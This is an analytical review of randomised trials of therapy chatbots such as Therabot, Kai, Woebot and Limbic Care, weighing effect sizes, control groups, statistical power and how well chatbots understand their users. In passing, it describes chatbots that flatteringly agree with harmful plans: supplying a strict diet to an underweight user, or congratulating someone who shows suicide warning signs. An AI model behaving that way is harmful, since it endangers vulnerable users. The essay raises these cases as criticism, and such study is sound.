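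Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, gave more striking figures: a 51% reduction in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These percentages compare Therabot's users with themselves eight weeks earlier. Over the same eight weeks, people on the waiting list improved by more than half as much on the PHQ-9 without the chatbot. A user who credits Therabot with all her improvement since installing it is, on average, giving it about twice the credit that the trial supports.

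According to National Elf Service, the researchers suggested that Therabot succeeded because it was based on established therapies, was available at any hour, and allowed open-ended conversation. All three reasons are plausible, but the trial could not test them separately. About 27% of participants were also having other treatment, and 17 were having both medication and psychotherapy. Random assignment should have spread these people fairly evenly, so they probably do not explain the difference between the groups. But some of Therabot's users also had a clinician who could assess them.

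Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. The 106 users sent an average of about 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. That is a good record for a program that can write anything. But it is also about one correction for every eight users, and at that rate a service with a million users would need more than 120,000.

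A user's suicidal thoughts are a reason for staff to get in touch even if Therabot has replied well, so the 15 safety interventions do not show that it responded badly. They also do not show how these users would have fared with the chatbot alone.

### Kai

Kai is a commercial chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much larger trial of Kai with 995 university students in Israel who felt distressed. For 12 weeks, 336 students used Kai, 331 attended group therapy and 328 were on a waiting list. Kai offered open conversation, morning and evening routines, and exercises from CBT and several other therapies, and it kept track of earlier conversations. The therapy groups covered similar techniques in weekly 90-minute sessions with a licensed clinical psychologist.

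By the end, anxiety had improved by 2.15 points more on the GAD-7 with Kai than on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 2.65), and 2.17 points more than in group therapy. Depression had improved by 1.99 points more on the PHQ-9 with Kai than on the waiting list. Well-being also improved more with Kai than in either of the other groups, but trauma symptoms did not differ between the three.

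The two anxiety figures are almost the same, which means group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did. The averages behind this are in a second paper, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, published in July. It covers 977 students and has the same design and registration number, so it is almost certainly another report on the same trial and not a replication.

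| Group | GAD-7 before | GAD-7 after | Change | PHQ-9 before | PHQ-9 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 | 7.64 | 6.72 | −0.92 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 | 8.15 | 7.88 | −0.27 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 | 7.91 | 8.90 | +0.99 |

Anxiety among Kai's users fell by less than 1 point. More than half of the difference between them and the students on the waiting list came from anxiety rising in the waiting-list group. Anat Shoshani, the lead author, told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that the study took place during a long period of national stress, which probably affected the students' emotional state. Kai may therefore have done more to keep students' anxiety from rising than to relieve the anxiety they already had. That would be a valuable benefit, but it is different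 from successfully treating an anxiety disorder. The average student had only mild symptoms at the start.

The format of group therapy may partly explain why it failed to help with anxiety. Each group had about 20 members and met for twelve 90-minute sessions, so even if the psychologist never spoke, an equal share of the time would have given each member only about 54 minutes to speak over the whole course. Kai's users spent an estimated 82 minutes a week in private conversation with the chatbot, at times they chose. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that differences in dose, access and personalisation may explain part of the result.

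Doing better than this group therapy on anxiety is weak evidence that Kai has a therapist's skill, because students on the waiting list did just as well as those in the groups. Depression is a fairer comparison, since group therapy beat the waiting list by 1.25 points in the July paper. Kai's lead over group therapy was only 0.65 points, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Kai's best result against human therapists was on well-being. Group therapy improved it somewhat compared with waiting, and Kai's users gained 5.6 points more than those in group therapy on a 100-point scale.

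The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), also describes a second experiment, which would compare Kai with individual counselling at the university. That would be a much harder test for the chatbot, because in individual counselling the counsellor can tailor the whole session to one student.

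The trauma results show why a trial needs a comparison group. Among students who began with an anxiety score of 10 or more on the GAD-7, 57% of Kai's users ended below 10, compared with 7% of the waiting list. Among those who began above a similar cut-off for trauma symptoms, 58% of Kai's users ended below it, but so did 54% of the waiting list. If the trial had included only Kai's users, the chatbot would have looked as effective for trauma as for anxiety.

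The lack of an effect on trauma also counts slightly in Kai's favour. All the outcomes were self-reports, and the students knew which treatment they were getting. If grateful users had just answered every question more positively, their trauma scores should also have improved more than the other groups' scores. However, most students had few trauma symptoms at the start, so no treatment had much room to reduce them.

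Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. This matters because therapies tend to do better in trials by researchers who favour them, according to the review by Cuijpers and colleagues. As precautions, an assistant with no connection to the company carried out the random assignment, and the analysts did not know which group was which. However, the researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, after enrolment had begun. The registration lists substance use as a primary outcome, but neither paper includes it among its main outcomes. The anxiety result may still be correct, but an independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

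### What users' alliance ratings measure

Users of both chatbots reported a good alliance. Therabot's users gave it an average score of 3.59 on the Working Alliance Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Outpatients give human therapists similar scores. Dolan reports that students rated Kai as warm and professional as the psychologists who led the groups.

Students who reported a stronger alliance with Kai also improved more. In Shoshani and colleagues' statistical model, the standardised coefficient (β) between alliance and symptoms was −0.58. For a student whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger than another's, the model predicted 0.58 standard deviations more improvement in symptoms. The coefficient is about twice the size of the correlation of 0.278 in human psychotherapy, although a coefficient from such a model is not directly comparable with a plain correlation.

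This does not show that the alliance matters twice as much with a chatbot. Most studies of human therapy measured the alliance during treatment and the outcome at the end. The registration for the Kai trial schedules the ratings of Kai for three months, the same point as the final symptom questionnaires. When someone fills in both at about the same time, anything that affects her answers in general will make the two agree. A student who has just passed her exams may feel calmer and also rate the app more favourably. If mood on the day had a correlation of 0.76 with each questionnaire, the two questionnaires would correlate at 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58, even if the alliance had no effect on symptoms. Mood probably has a weaker influence than that, but other things could also produce the link.

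Improvement can also come before the alliance, as it can in human therapy. The same problem affects the finding in the July paper that students who sent more messages improved more, because people tend to keep using something that seems to help.

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning users to a warm or a matter-of-fact version of the same chatbot. This would be more practical than the similar experiment that Cuijpers and colleagues suggested for human therapists, because software can deliver the same exercises in two tones.

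The Kai trial also used a narrower measure than "alliance" suggests. It adapted a scale of how clients perceive a counsellor's behaviour, which, according to the registration, covered Kai's empathy and professional competence. Students can judge well enough whether Kai seemed kind, but they usually lack the clinical training to judge its professional competence.

An older survey separates the parts of the alliance more clearly. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy et al., 2021) analysed answers from 36,070 people who had started using Woebot within the previous five days. Woebot itself asked the questions, with "Woebot" in place of "therapist". On a scale from 1 to 5, users gave an average of 3.84 for bond, 3.25 for agreement on goals and 2.99 for agreement on tasks. The bond score was close to those an earlier study had found after weeks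 of treatment, which were 4.0 in individual CBT and 3.8 in group CBT.

Darcy and several co-authors worked for Woebot's maker, and only about a fifth of registered users answered the questions, so the averages may well be too high. Users gave their highest average score, 4.20, to the statement that they and Woebot respect each other, and their lowest, 2.53, to the statement that the sessions had made it clearer how they might change. Many users were evidently willing to say that a largely scripted program respected them before it had helped them see what to do.

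These scores also suggest that the questionnaire is not a sensitive test of understanding. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, found an average of 3.64 among people who had installed Wysa, another mental health app, within the previous five days. Therabot scored 3.59, even though it writes new replies and can take the earlier conversation into account, while Wysa has mainly chosen from stored replies. The users were too different to rank the two apps, but if functional understanding strongly affected these ratings, Therabot would probably have scored clearly higher.

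Agreeing on goals and tasks seems to require more understanding than forming a bond does. People form bonds with pets and with characters in novels, neither of which knows anything about their problems. A therapist has to find out what the client wants before they can agree on a goal, and find something that fits the client's life before they can agree on a task. If a user wants to get through her sister's funeral and the chatbot keeps suggesting a gratitude diary, she should give it a low score for tasks. Woebot's lower scores for goals and tasks fit this account, though five days may have been too short for users to see the point of the exercises.

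A low score can therefore reveal that a chatbot has misunderstood someone, but a high score does not show that it has understood them. The questionnaire records whether the user thinks they and the chatbot agree, and a chatbot can get agreement most easily by accepting whatever the user proposes. For example, an underweight woman who wants to lose another five kilos might ask for a strict meal plan. A chatbot that supplies it has agreed with her on both the goal and the task. A competent therapist would have to question the goal, and might get a worse rating that week for doing so.

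### Pooled results from many trials

Therabot and Kai did better than the average generative chatbot. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang et al., 2025) combined 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots and of hybrids that also use stored replies. Some trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list or no treatment, and others with an alternative such as routine care or reading material. The average effect on depression, anxiety and other problems was small to medium, at 0.30, and only just distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). The effect was 0.49 for depression alone and 0.43 for anxiety, but the interval for anxiety included zero.

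The trials' results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new but similar setting would probably lie, ran from −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. The results varied partly because the trials tested very different things. Of the trials that measured anxiety, one used ChatGPT to help explain knee surgery to patients deciding whether to consent to it, and another used chatbots in an English-speaking course for Chinese students.

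This variety also complicates the analysis's comparison of two kinds of chatbot. Chatbots designed mainly for company or emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, and those designed mainly for a task had almost none. This difference is weak evidence that warmth matters more than technique, because the "task" category put therapeutic exercises together with jobs such as language teaching. For the same reason, we can infer little from the category's low average about whether CBT techniques work when a chatbot delivers them.

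Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias. They also found signs that trials with significant results were more likely to be in the analysis, but correcting for this did not lower the estimate.

Other recent meta-analyses give similar figures for depression but differ on anxiety. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues) included 39 trials of all types of chatbot up to October 2025, only 8 of which tested generative chatbots. It found effects of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an effect of 0.40 for depression but only 0.03 for anxiety, which was not significant. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a meta-analysis of 11 trials, found an effect of 0.46 for depression, but the interval included zero.

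Kai's lead of 2.15 points on anxiety corresponds to an effect size of about 0.44, since the students' GAD-7 scores had a standard deviation of nearly 5 when the trial began. That is well above most of the pooled estimates for anxiety. In another recent trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, young adults who used an AI program improved, as did those who had human peer counsellors, but neither group did significantly better than people who got no intervention.

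### People outside the trials

The Kai trial excluded students with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder, those in a psychiatric crisis, and those already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. These exclusions are sensible, since few ethics committees would let researchers put a suicidal student on a waiting list for 12 weeks. But, as in the Swedish study of CBT, the average result covers only people who passed a screening. In the July paper, 33 of the 1,032 students assessed met an exclusion criterion, which is only about 3% but includes the people a wrong reply could harm most.

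Some students could still have become suicidal during the trial, though a study of this size will contain few crises. Kai did not have to handle them alone. Software scanned every message for signs of acute distress and supplied crisis hotline numbers when it found any. Licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations and could contact the student directly. The trial therefore tested the chatbot and its clinical team together.

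The clinicians also depended on the software to alert them. A message about giving away a cat and paying the rent up to Friday contains none of the obvious warning words, so a filter might not flag it. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to read a sample of the conversations that the software did not flag.

The researchers behind each chatbot treat human oversight as essential. Dartmouth quotes Heinz as saying that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully on its own in mental health. Shoshani told Dolan that clinicians should monitor the AI constantly.

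General-purpose chatbots usually have no clinical team monitoring them, and researchers have rarely followed real patients who use them. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models, only 7 of which collected new data as people used the model. Most of the others tested the models on invented cases or old records. The review concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use, including for therapeutic conversation and crisis response.

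After 12 weeks in the Kai trial, the chatbot's users were less likely to say that they intended to seek traditional therapy. That is reasonable for a student who has recovered, and it frees a place for somebody else. But a student whose main problem is trauma may also feel calmer and better supported, and may put off looking for a therapist, even though Kai's users did no better than the waiting list on trauma symptoms.

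## Chatbot trials with another program or a workbook as the control

A chatbot that does better than an active control, such as another program or a workbook, must be offering more than something to do and a reason to expect help. Some chatbots have done better than a book. But when researchers compared a chatbot with another conversational program, or with a workbook containing the same exercises, they found no clear difference, though some of these trials were too small to detect one.

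### Woebot, ELIZA and ChatGPT

The 2017 Woebot trial was an early attempt at a fairer comparison. Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 students who felt depressed or anxious, assigned 34 to Woebot, and sent the other 36 a US National Institute of Mental Health e-book about depression among college students. Two to three weeks later, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group averaged 13.7, an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

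The e-book described symptoms and treatments but taught no CBT. Woebot's advantage could have come from its CBT exercises, from the conversation, or from the messages it sent every day or two to get students talking. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the conversation from those of the content. In the e-book group, 31% dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. One of the researchers had founded the company that made Woebot.

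When the researchers asked Woebot's users what was worst about it, ten said that it misunderstood some of their answers or could not handle unexpected ones. Depression in their group still fell. These ten may not have been among the students who improved, but the group as a whole evidently could improve without a program that reliably understood its members.

*Can robots do therapy?* (Eltahawy, Essig and colleagues, 2024) compared Woebot with three alternatives, including ELIZA, the 1960s program that turns users' own words into questions. According to the website Mad in America, the researchers recruited 120 students with self-described anxiety or depression, of whom 65 completed the study. Of these, 18 used Woebot, 18 used ELIZA, 15 kept a journal in an app called Daylio, and 14 read educational material about depression. After two weeks, participants had improved on average, and the researchers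 detected no difference between the four groups.

When each group was analyzed separately, ELIZA's users improved significantly on all four outcomes and Woebot's users only on anxiety. This does not show that ELIZA worked better. Suppose one group improves by 3 points and another by 2, each with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 1.4 points. The 3-point improvement is just statistically significant by the usual test, but the 2-point improvement is not. Yet the groups differ by only 1 point, with a standard error of about 2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

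The trial had no untreated group, so nobody knows how many of these students would have felt better after two weeks anyway. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by including a group that only filled in questionnaires. Of the 147 participants, 44 used ChatMind, an app whose generative chatbot offers solution-focused brief therapy, in which the therapist asks what the client wants to change and helps them find a small step towards it. Another 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT as an active comparison. The two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions over three weeks.

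Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires alone (d = −0.47; negative means fewer symptoms) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = −0.44). The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or how much depression interfered with daily life.

This result could mean that ChatMind's therapeutic design added nothing, but ChatGPT may well have suggested therapeutic techniques of its own. It has learned from a great deal of text about therapy, and Kuta and colleagues asked its users to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot. Also, only 17 of ChatMind's 44 users completed all nine sessions, compared with 38 of the 60 people using ChatGPT, and this lower completion rate could have hidden any advantage of ChatMind's design.

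### The same exercises in a workbook

To find out what conversation adds, researchers need to keep the exercises the same and change only how people receive them. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) came close in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They randomly assigned 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to the app Limbic Care or a digital workbook. Both had the same CBT lessons and exercises, arranged in courses on worry, low mood and sleep. The workbook presented them as text and pictures with boxes to fill in, while the app's generative chatbot took people through them in conversation. But the app also had open-ended chat and "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explored a problem and then recommended an exercise for it.

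Over six weeks, people opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. Yet depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, a difference that was not significant. The app's users found it easier to use and more personal, but they were not significantly more satisfied with it and did not rate it significantly more useful.

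Nearly four times as much use brought no extra relief. Perhaps fifteen minutes with the right exercises gives most of the benefit such material can offer. Or perhaps neither version did much, and people who had joined the trial at a bad time recovered on their own. McFadyen and colleagues think the materials probably helped, partly because people who spent longer with either version improved faster. But, as with the Kai users who sent more messages, these people may have used the materials more because they were recovering. The same doubt applies to the larger falls in anxiety among people who did more guided sessions, since users chose whether to do them.

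Limbic, which makes the app, took part in the research, and the team had expected the app to reduce symptoms more than the workbook. Bias toward the product is therefore unlikely to explain the tie. If the result holds for other apps, the CBT exercises that the e-book lacked explain Woebot's lead in 2017 better than the conversation does.

In pooled results, chatbots look better against a book than against a waiting list, the reverse of what one would expect. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an effect on depression of 0.53 in five trials that used a book as the control, 0.19 in three that used a waiting list, and 0.09, which was not significant, in two that used conventional care. This probably does not mean that reading a book is worse than waiting. Four of the five book trials recruited students or other young adults, and chatbots had larger effects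 in younger people. More than half of the waiting-list participants came from a single trial in Malawi, in which the effect was 0.07. Comparing a chatbot's results across separate trials does not separate the effect of the control from the effects of other differences between the trials.

### When "no difference found" means no difference

A trial that finds no significant difference has shown only that chance could explain whatever difference it observed. How much that tells us depends on the size of the trial. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. To meet this standard, the true difference between two groups of n₁ and n₂ people must be at least

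d ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

For two groups of 18, this gives 0.93, or about 0.95 after a small-sample correction. For groups of 44 and 60, it gives 0.56. The table's last column shows these figures in PHQ-9 points, assuming a standard deviation of 5.

| Trial | Groups | Smallest d it could reliably detect | In PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eltahawy and colleagues | Woebot (18), ELIZA (18) | 0.95 | 4.8 |
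| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Woebot (34), e-book (36) | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind (44), ChatGPT (60) | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Limbic Care (322), workbook (209) | 0.25 | 1.2 |

These are approximations, because adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive and missing data make it less so. Kuta and colleagues lost many participants, but their paper is inconsistent about how many. The text implies that 92 of the 147 completed the final questionnaire, while one table implies 71.

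Only the workbook trial comes close to being able to detect a d of 0.24, the threshold Cuijpers and colleagues used for depression. If Woebot had been 3 points better than ELIZA on the PHQ-9, the trial that compared them would more likely than not have missed the difference.

For this reason, the tie with ELIZA should hardly change anyone's opinion of Woebot. Suppose a competent chatbot would outperform ELIZA by 0.3 standard deviations, and a merely warm one would do no better than ELIZA. With 18 people per group, a trial would find a significant advantage only about 14% of the time for the competent chatbot and, by luck, 2.5% of the time for the warm one. The probability of finding no significant advantage is therefore about 0.86 if the chatbot is competent and 0.975 if it is merely warm. Someone who was 50% confident that the chatbot was competent should lower that to 0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.975),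 or about 47%.

Kuta and colleagues' two chatbots tied, but the confidence interval for the difference between them runs from 2.6 PHQ-9 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's favour. A difference at either end would be about as large as the benefit that each chatbot had over no treatment.

To show that two treatments are about equally good, researchers need a different kind of trial, in which they choose in advance the largest difference they will ignore, called the margin. In a non-inferiority trial, the confidence interval must rule out the new treatment being worse than the established one by more than the margin. In an equivalence trial, it must rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction, which takes more participants. To have the usual 80% chance of success when the treatments really are equal, a non-inferiority trial needs about 2 × (2.8 × standard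 deviation ÷ margin)² people per group. If the standard deviation is 5 points and the margin is 2, that is 98 people per group with complete data. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the number to 392.

*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-inferiority trial at a children's hospital in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 141 teenagers to a version of Woebot for adolescents or to four weekly sessions of group CBT by video. They measured depression with the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicide and self-harm, and used a non-inferiority margin of 2 points. After four weeks, the app group scored 0.67 points lower than the CBT group. At the least favorable end of the confidence interval, the app was 0.96 points worse than CBT, which is within the margin, so it met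 the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

This success is weaker evidence than it seems, because depression in the CBT group fell by only 1.7 points over the four weeks. Even if the CBT caused all of that improvement, a treatment with no effect would have been only 1.7 points worse, which is within the margin. A non-inferiority trial is informative only if the established treatment worked for the people in that trial, and Gleason and colleagues could not check this without an untreated group. The Kai trial showed that group therapy sometimes does no better than waiting.

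McFadyen and colleagues had also planned a non-inferiority trial but analysed it as a test of whether the app was better than the workbook. Their trial is still the best evidence here that the two worked equally well. Given its margin of error, a difference in depression of more than about 1 point is unlikely in either direction. In a further analysis, the results were about six times as likely if the app and the workbook were equally good as if they differed, given standard assumptions about how large a difference might be.

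A workbook cannot ask a question or notice that its reader has stopped sleeping. If people improve as much with a workbook as with a chatbot, their improvement is poor evidence that the chatbot can do these things. The chatbot may still be able to do them, but finding out would require a measure other than symptom scores.

### How much a positive trial should change our minds

Suppose 80% of competent chatbots would show a benefit in a trial, and so would 70% of those that are merely warm. If we initially think a chatbot is 50% likely to be competent, a positive result should raise that probability only to about 53%. If the chatbot instead passed a test that 90% of competent chatbots pass but only 30% of merely warm ones do, the probability should rise from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. In such a test, a user might mention in passing that she has stopped taking her medication, and researchers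 would check whether the chatbot takes this into account later.

All four percentages are invented, and someone who trusts symptom scores more could argue that 70% is too high. If merely warm chatbots succeeded 40% of the time, a positive trial would raise the belief to 67%. However, the students who used ELIZA and the people who used a workbook also improved, which is a reason to prefer 70% when the control is a waiting list.

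More trials of the same kind do not help much. Their results aren't independent, because a warm but incompetent chatbot that relieves symptoms in one trial will probably do so in the next, for the same reasons. Even if they were independent, it would take about eight positive trials to raise the belief that the chatbot is competent as far as the single better test does.

A better control can make a trial far more informative. One such control would be a chatbot that is as friendly, available and convincing as the one being tested, but has no skill. If competent chatbots would beat it half the time and merely warm ones 5% of the time, a win should raise the belief that the tested chatbot is competent from 50% to 91%. None of the trials above had a result like this.

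### The objection that benefit is enough

Many people will find this concern with competence irrelevant. Someone whose depression has lifted has what she wanted, whether the improvement came from a technique, from hope or from having someone to talk to at midnight. Doctors have often used treatments before anyone knew how they worked, and people recommend workbooks without asking whether they are competent. If people open an app more than twice as often as a workbook, the app has a practical advantage, since a treatment cannot help people who never use it.

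Much of this objection is right. A chatbot that reliably lowers an adult's mild symptoms is worth having, and it would be unreasonable to withhold it until researchers had worked out why it helps. A tie with a workbook is also not a failure if both relieve symptoms, because people then have two useful options.

A workbook is a poor comparison for a chatbot when something goes wrong, because a chatbot's answers can make a user's bad plan seem sensible. A workbook's reader knows that it will not respond to what she writes in the boxes. The chatbot congratulated the woman who had given away her cat, which a workbook could not have done.

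These trials also measured benefit in people who were unlikely to need much judgement from the program. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. In Gleason and colleagues' trial, the hospital had already assessed every teenager and referred only those without active safety concerns, psychosis, an eating disorder or bipolar disorder. Benefit may well be enough for a patient who has been assessed in this way, because a clinician has already supplied the competence. That doesn't show it is enough for someone with severe depression whom nobody has assessed.

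Patients can also get worse during treatment, and somebody has to notice. In the trial by Gleason and colleagues, staff phoned parents every two weeks, and a clinician was on call at all hours. One teenager in the app group had worsening anxiety and another had intrusive thoughts. Staff learned about both from parents, four weeks after the teenagers' access to the app had ended. The app's safety filter, which looked for listed words and phrases, raised three alarms during the trial. One teenager had asked for help for a friend, another wanted help getting a gift card, and a third had mentioned "dyed" hair.

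Trials of this size also cannot rule out rare dangers. McFadyen and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events among the 322 people assigned to the app. As a rule of thumb, when something happens to none of n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is roughly 1 in 107. At that rate, a service with a million similar users could have more than 9,000 serious events in six weeks. The true rate is probably much lower, but this trial cannot show that.

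The benefit itself may not last as long as the objection assumes. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety three months later. It also argues that satisfaction surveys and empathy ratings, which researchers often use to evaluate these chatbots, do not reflect whether a chatbot is clinically safe.

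*Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, a review from the American Psychoanalytic Association, raises the possibility that a chatbot that fails to help will put people off therapy altogether. Trial results so far are mixed. Kai's users became less likely to seek traditional therapy, whereas Limbic Care's users became more inclined to try a human therapist, as did the people with the workbook. The risk may depend on what the chatbot tells people about its own limits and where else to get help.

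The objection therefore holds for mild problems, particularly when a person has assessed the user and will notice if things get worse. But it doesn't hold for a service that millions of people use without that assessment or monitoring, because the chatbot then has to make those judgements itself.

### Trials that could separate the ingredients

The best way to find out what an ingredient does is to vary it and keep everything else the same, as researchers tried to do in component studies of human therapy. This is easier with software than with human therapists.

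One experiment has varied something close to warmth. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity, to vary how much an AI tried to form a relationship with the user. Over a month of conversations, the relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood in the moment by 2.5 percentage points more than the relationship-avoiding AI. This effect faded with repeated use, and long-term well-being did not benefit. If the same holds for people with depression, warmth could explain why users feel better after a conversation, but not a fall in symptoms that lasts for weeks.

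Other experiments vary what people talk about or whether anything replies:

- In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), the comparison group wrote in a journal for as long as the others talked to a chatbot. Journaling provides disclosure without a reply. The study concluded that the chatbot conversations improved well-being, but it measured how people felt at the time, not whether a disorder improved.
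- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. If company alone were the active ingredient, talking about non-personal topics should help as much as talking about personal ones. The finding in its title, that emotional support is better only when people choose it, suggests that random assignment may understate the benefit to people who seek it out.
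- Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested advice in a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed a personal matter with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People readily followed the advice, but it did not improve their well-being. Willingness to act on a chatbot's advice is therefore a poor sign that the advice is any good.

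*Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) tested a new system against an existing tool in which a language model helps people question negative thoughts. Both groups got a credible AI program, so the comparison was fairer than one with a waiting list or an e-book. But the main outcomes were stress and user experience, and no participants showed signs of distress serious enough to require a staff response. Better results on those outcomes would not show that either program could handle such distress.

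Two ingredients can be tested at once with a factorial design. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign people to four versions of a chatbot, which are warm or matter-of-fact and either include CBT exercises or leave them out. The average falls in PHQ-9 scores might look like this:

| | Without exercises | With exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Matter-of-fact | 2 | 3 |
| Warm | 4 | 7 |

Warmth adds 2 points without exercises and 4 points with them, perhaps because people are more willing to try an exercise that a friendly program suggests. McAleavey and Castonguay wanted researchers to study this kind of interaction in human therapy. Detecting an interaction takes a large trial, typically with at least four times as many participants as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

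Testing a chatbot's functional understanding of its users requires a separate comparison. Researchers could give one group a chatbot that remembers what each user has told it, and another group an equally friendly chatbot that tailors its suggestions to a different user with a similar diagnosis. If both groups improved equally, accurate knowledge of the individual would not explain the benefit. Asking users for their impressions can't replace this comparison. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studied personalised language models, asked people whether a conversation had felt intimate or deep and whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. A user could answer yes to both questions even if the chatbot had confused her with someone else.

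Crisis handling is the one component that researchers cannot ethically remove from half of the chatbots to see who comes to harm. They have to test it directly, by examining how a chatbot responds when someone appears to be in danger.

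## Expert ratings of chatbot sessions and the question of understanding

Crisis handling is only one part of competence. Supervisors assess much of the rest in trainee therapists by scoring their sessions on a standard scale, and researchers have begun to score chatbot sessions the same way. These scores are better evidence of competence than symptom questionnaires because raters judge what the chatbot did rather than how the user felt afterwards.

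### Full sessions on a therapist's scale

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, had 65 young adults each take part in one CBT session with a chatbot. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes the set-up. The participants were university students with problems such as anxiety about presentations, occasional worrying or perfectionism, and the researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. Sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages. In the background, a second language model tracked the conversation and the time, and steered the chatbot from making contact with the student to identifying the problem, applying a technique and closing the session.

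Trained graduate students read the transcripts and scored them on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. The standard version has eleven items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. A total of 40 usually counts as adequate. Six items cover general skills such as understanding, warmth and collaboration, and the other five cover CBT skills such as finding the thoughts that matter most and choosing a strategy for changing them. For comparison, the researchers pooled 18 earlier studies that used the same scale on human therapists.

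The chatbot reached the 40-point threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions, or 46%. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists. The human average is only just above the threshold, so many of the human therapists' sessions probably fell short too. Arthur Herbener, the lead author, told Dolan that the team was surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied between sessions. That variation matters more to a user than the 2-point gap between the averages.

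The gap is about 0.30 standard deviations, but it depends heavily on which human studies are included. Against the six studies with the best methods (not necessarily those with the best therapists), the chatbot was only 0.08 behind, a difference that chance could easily explain. Against five studies of medium quality, it was 0.52 ahead. Most of the overall deficit must therefore come from the remaining studies, which presumably had the weakest methods. This gives reason to doubt that the chatbot was really worse than the average therapist in this kind of research, but it does not establish that the two were equal, just as a tie in a small trial would not.

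The chatbot did better than human therapists at expressing empathy, validating the students' feelings and working collaboratively, but worse at identifying key beliefs, guiding students to their own discoveries and adapting its strategy to the individual. The total score can hide this pattern. A therapist who scores 5 on each of the six general items and 2 on each of the five specific ones gets 30 + 10 = 40 points and passes, even though they may have spent much of the session on the wrong problem.

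This is roughly what we should expect from a chatbot that converses better than it understands. "That sounds exhausting" suits almost any anxious student, but finding a student's key belief requires using what that student has said. Suppose two students dread giving presentations, one because she thinks she will forget her words and the other because classmates used to mock his accent. Rehearsing may be most of what the first student needs, but the second could know every word and still be afraid to speak.

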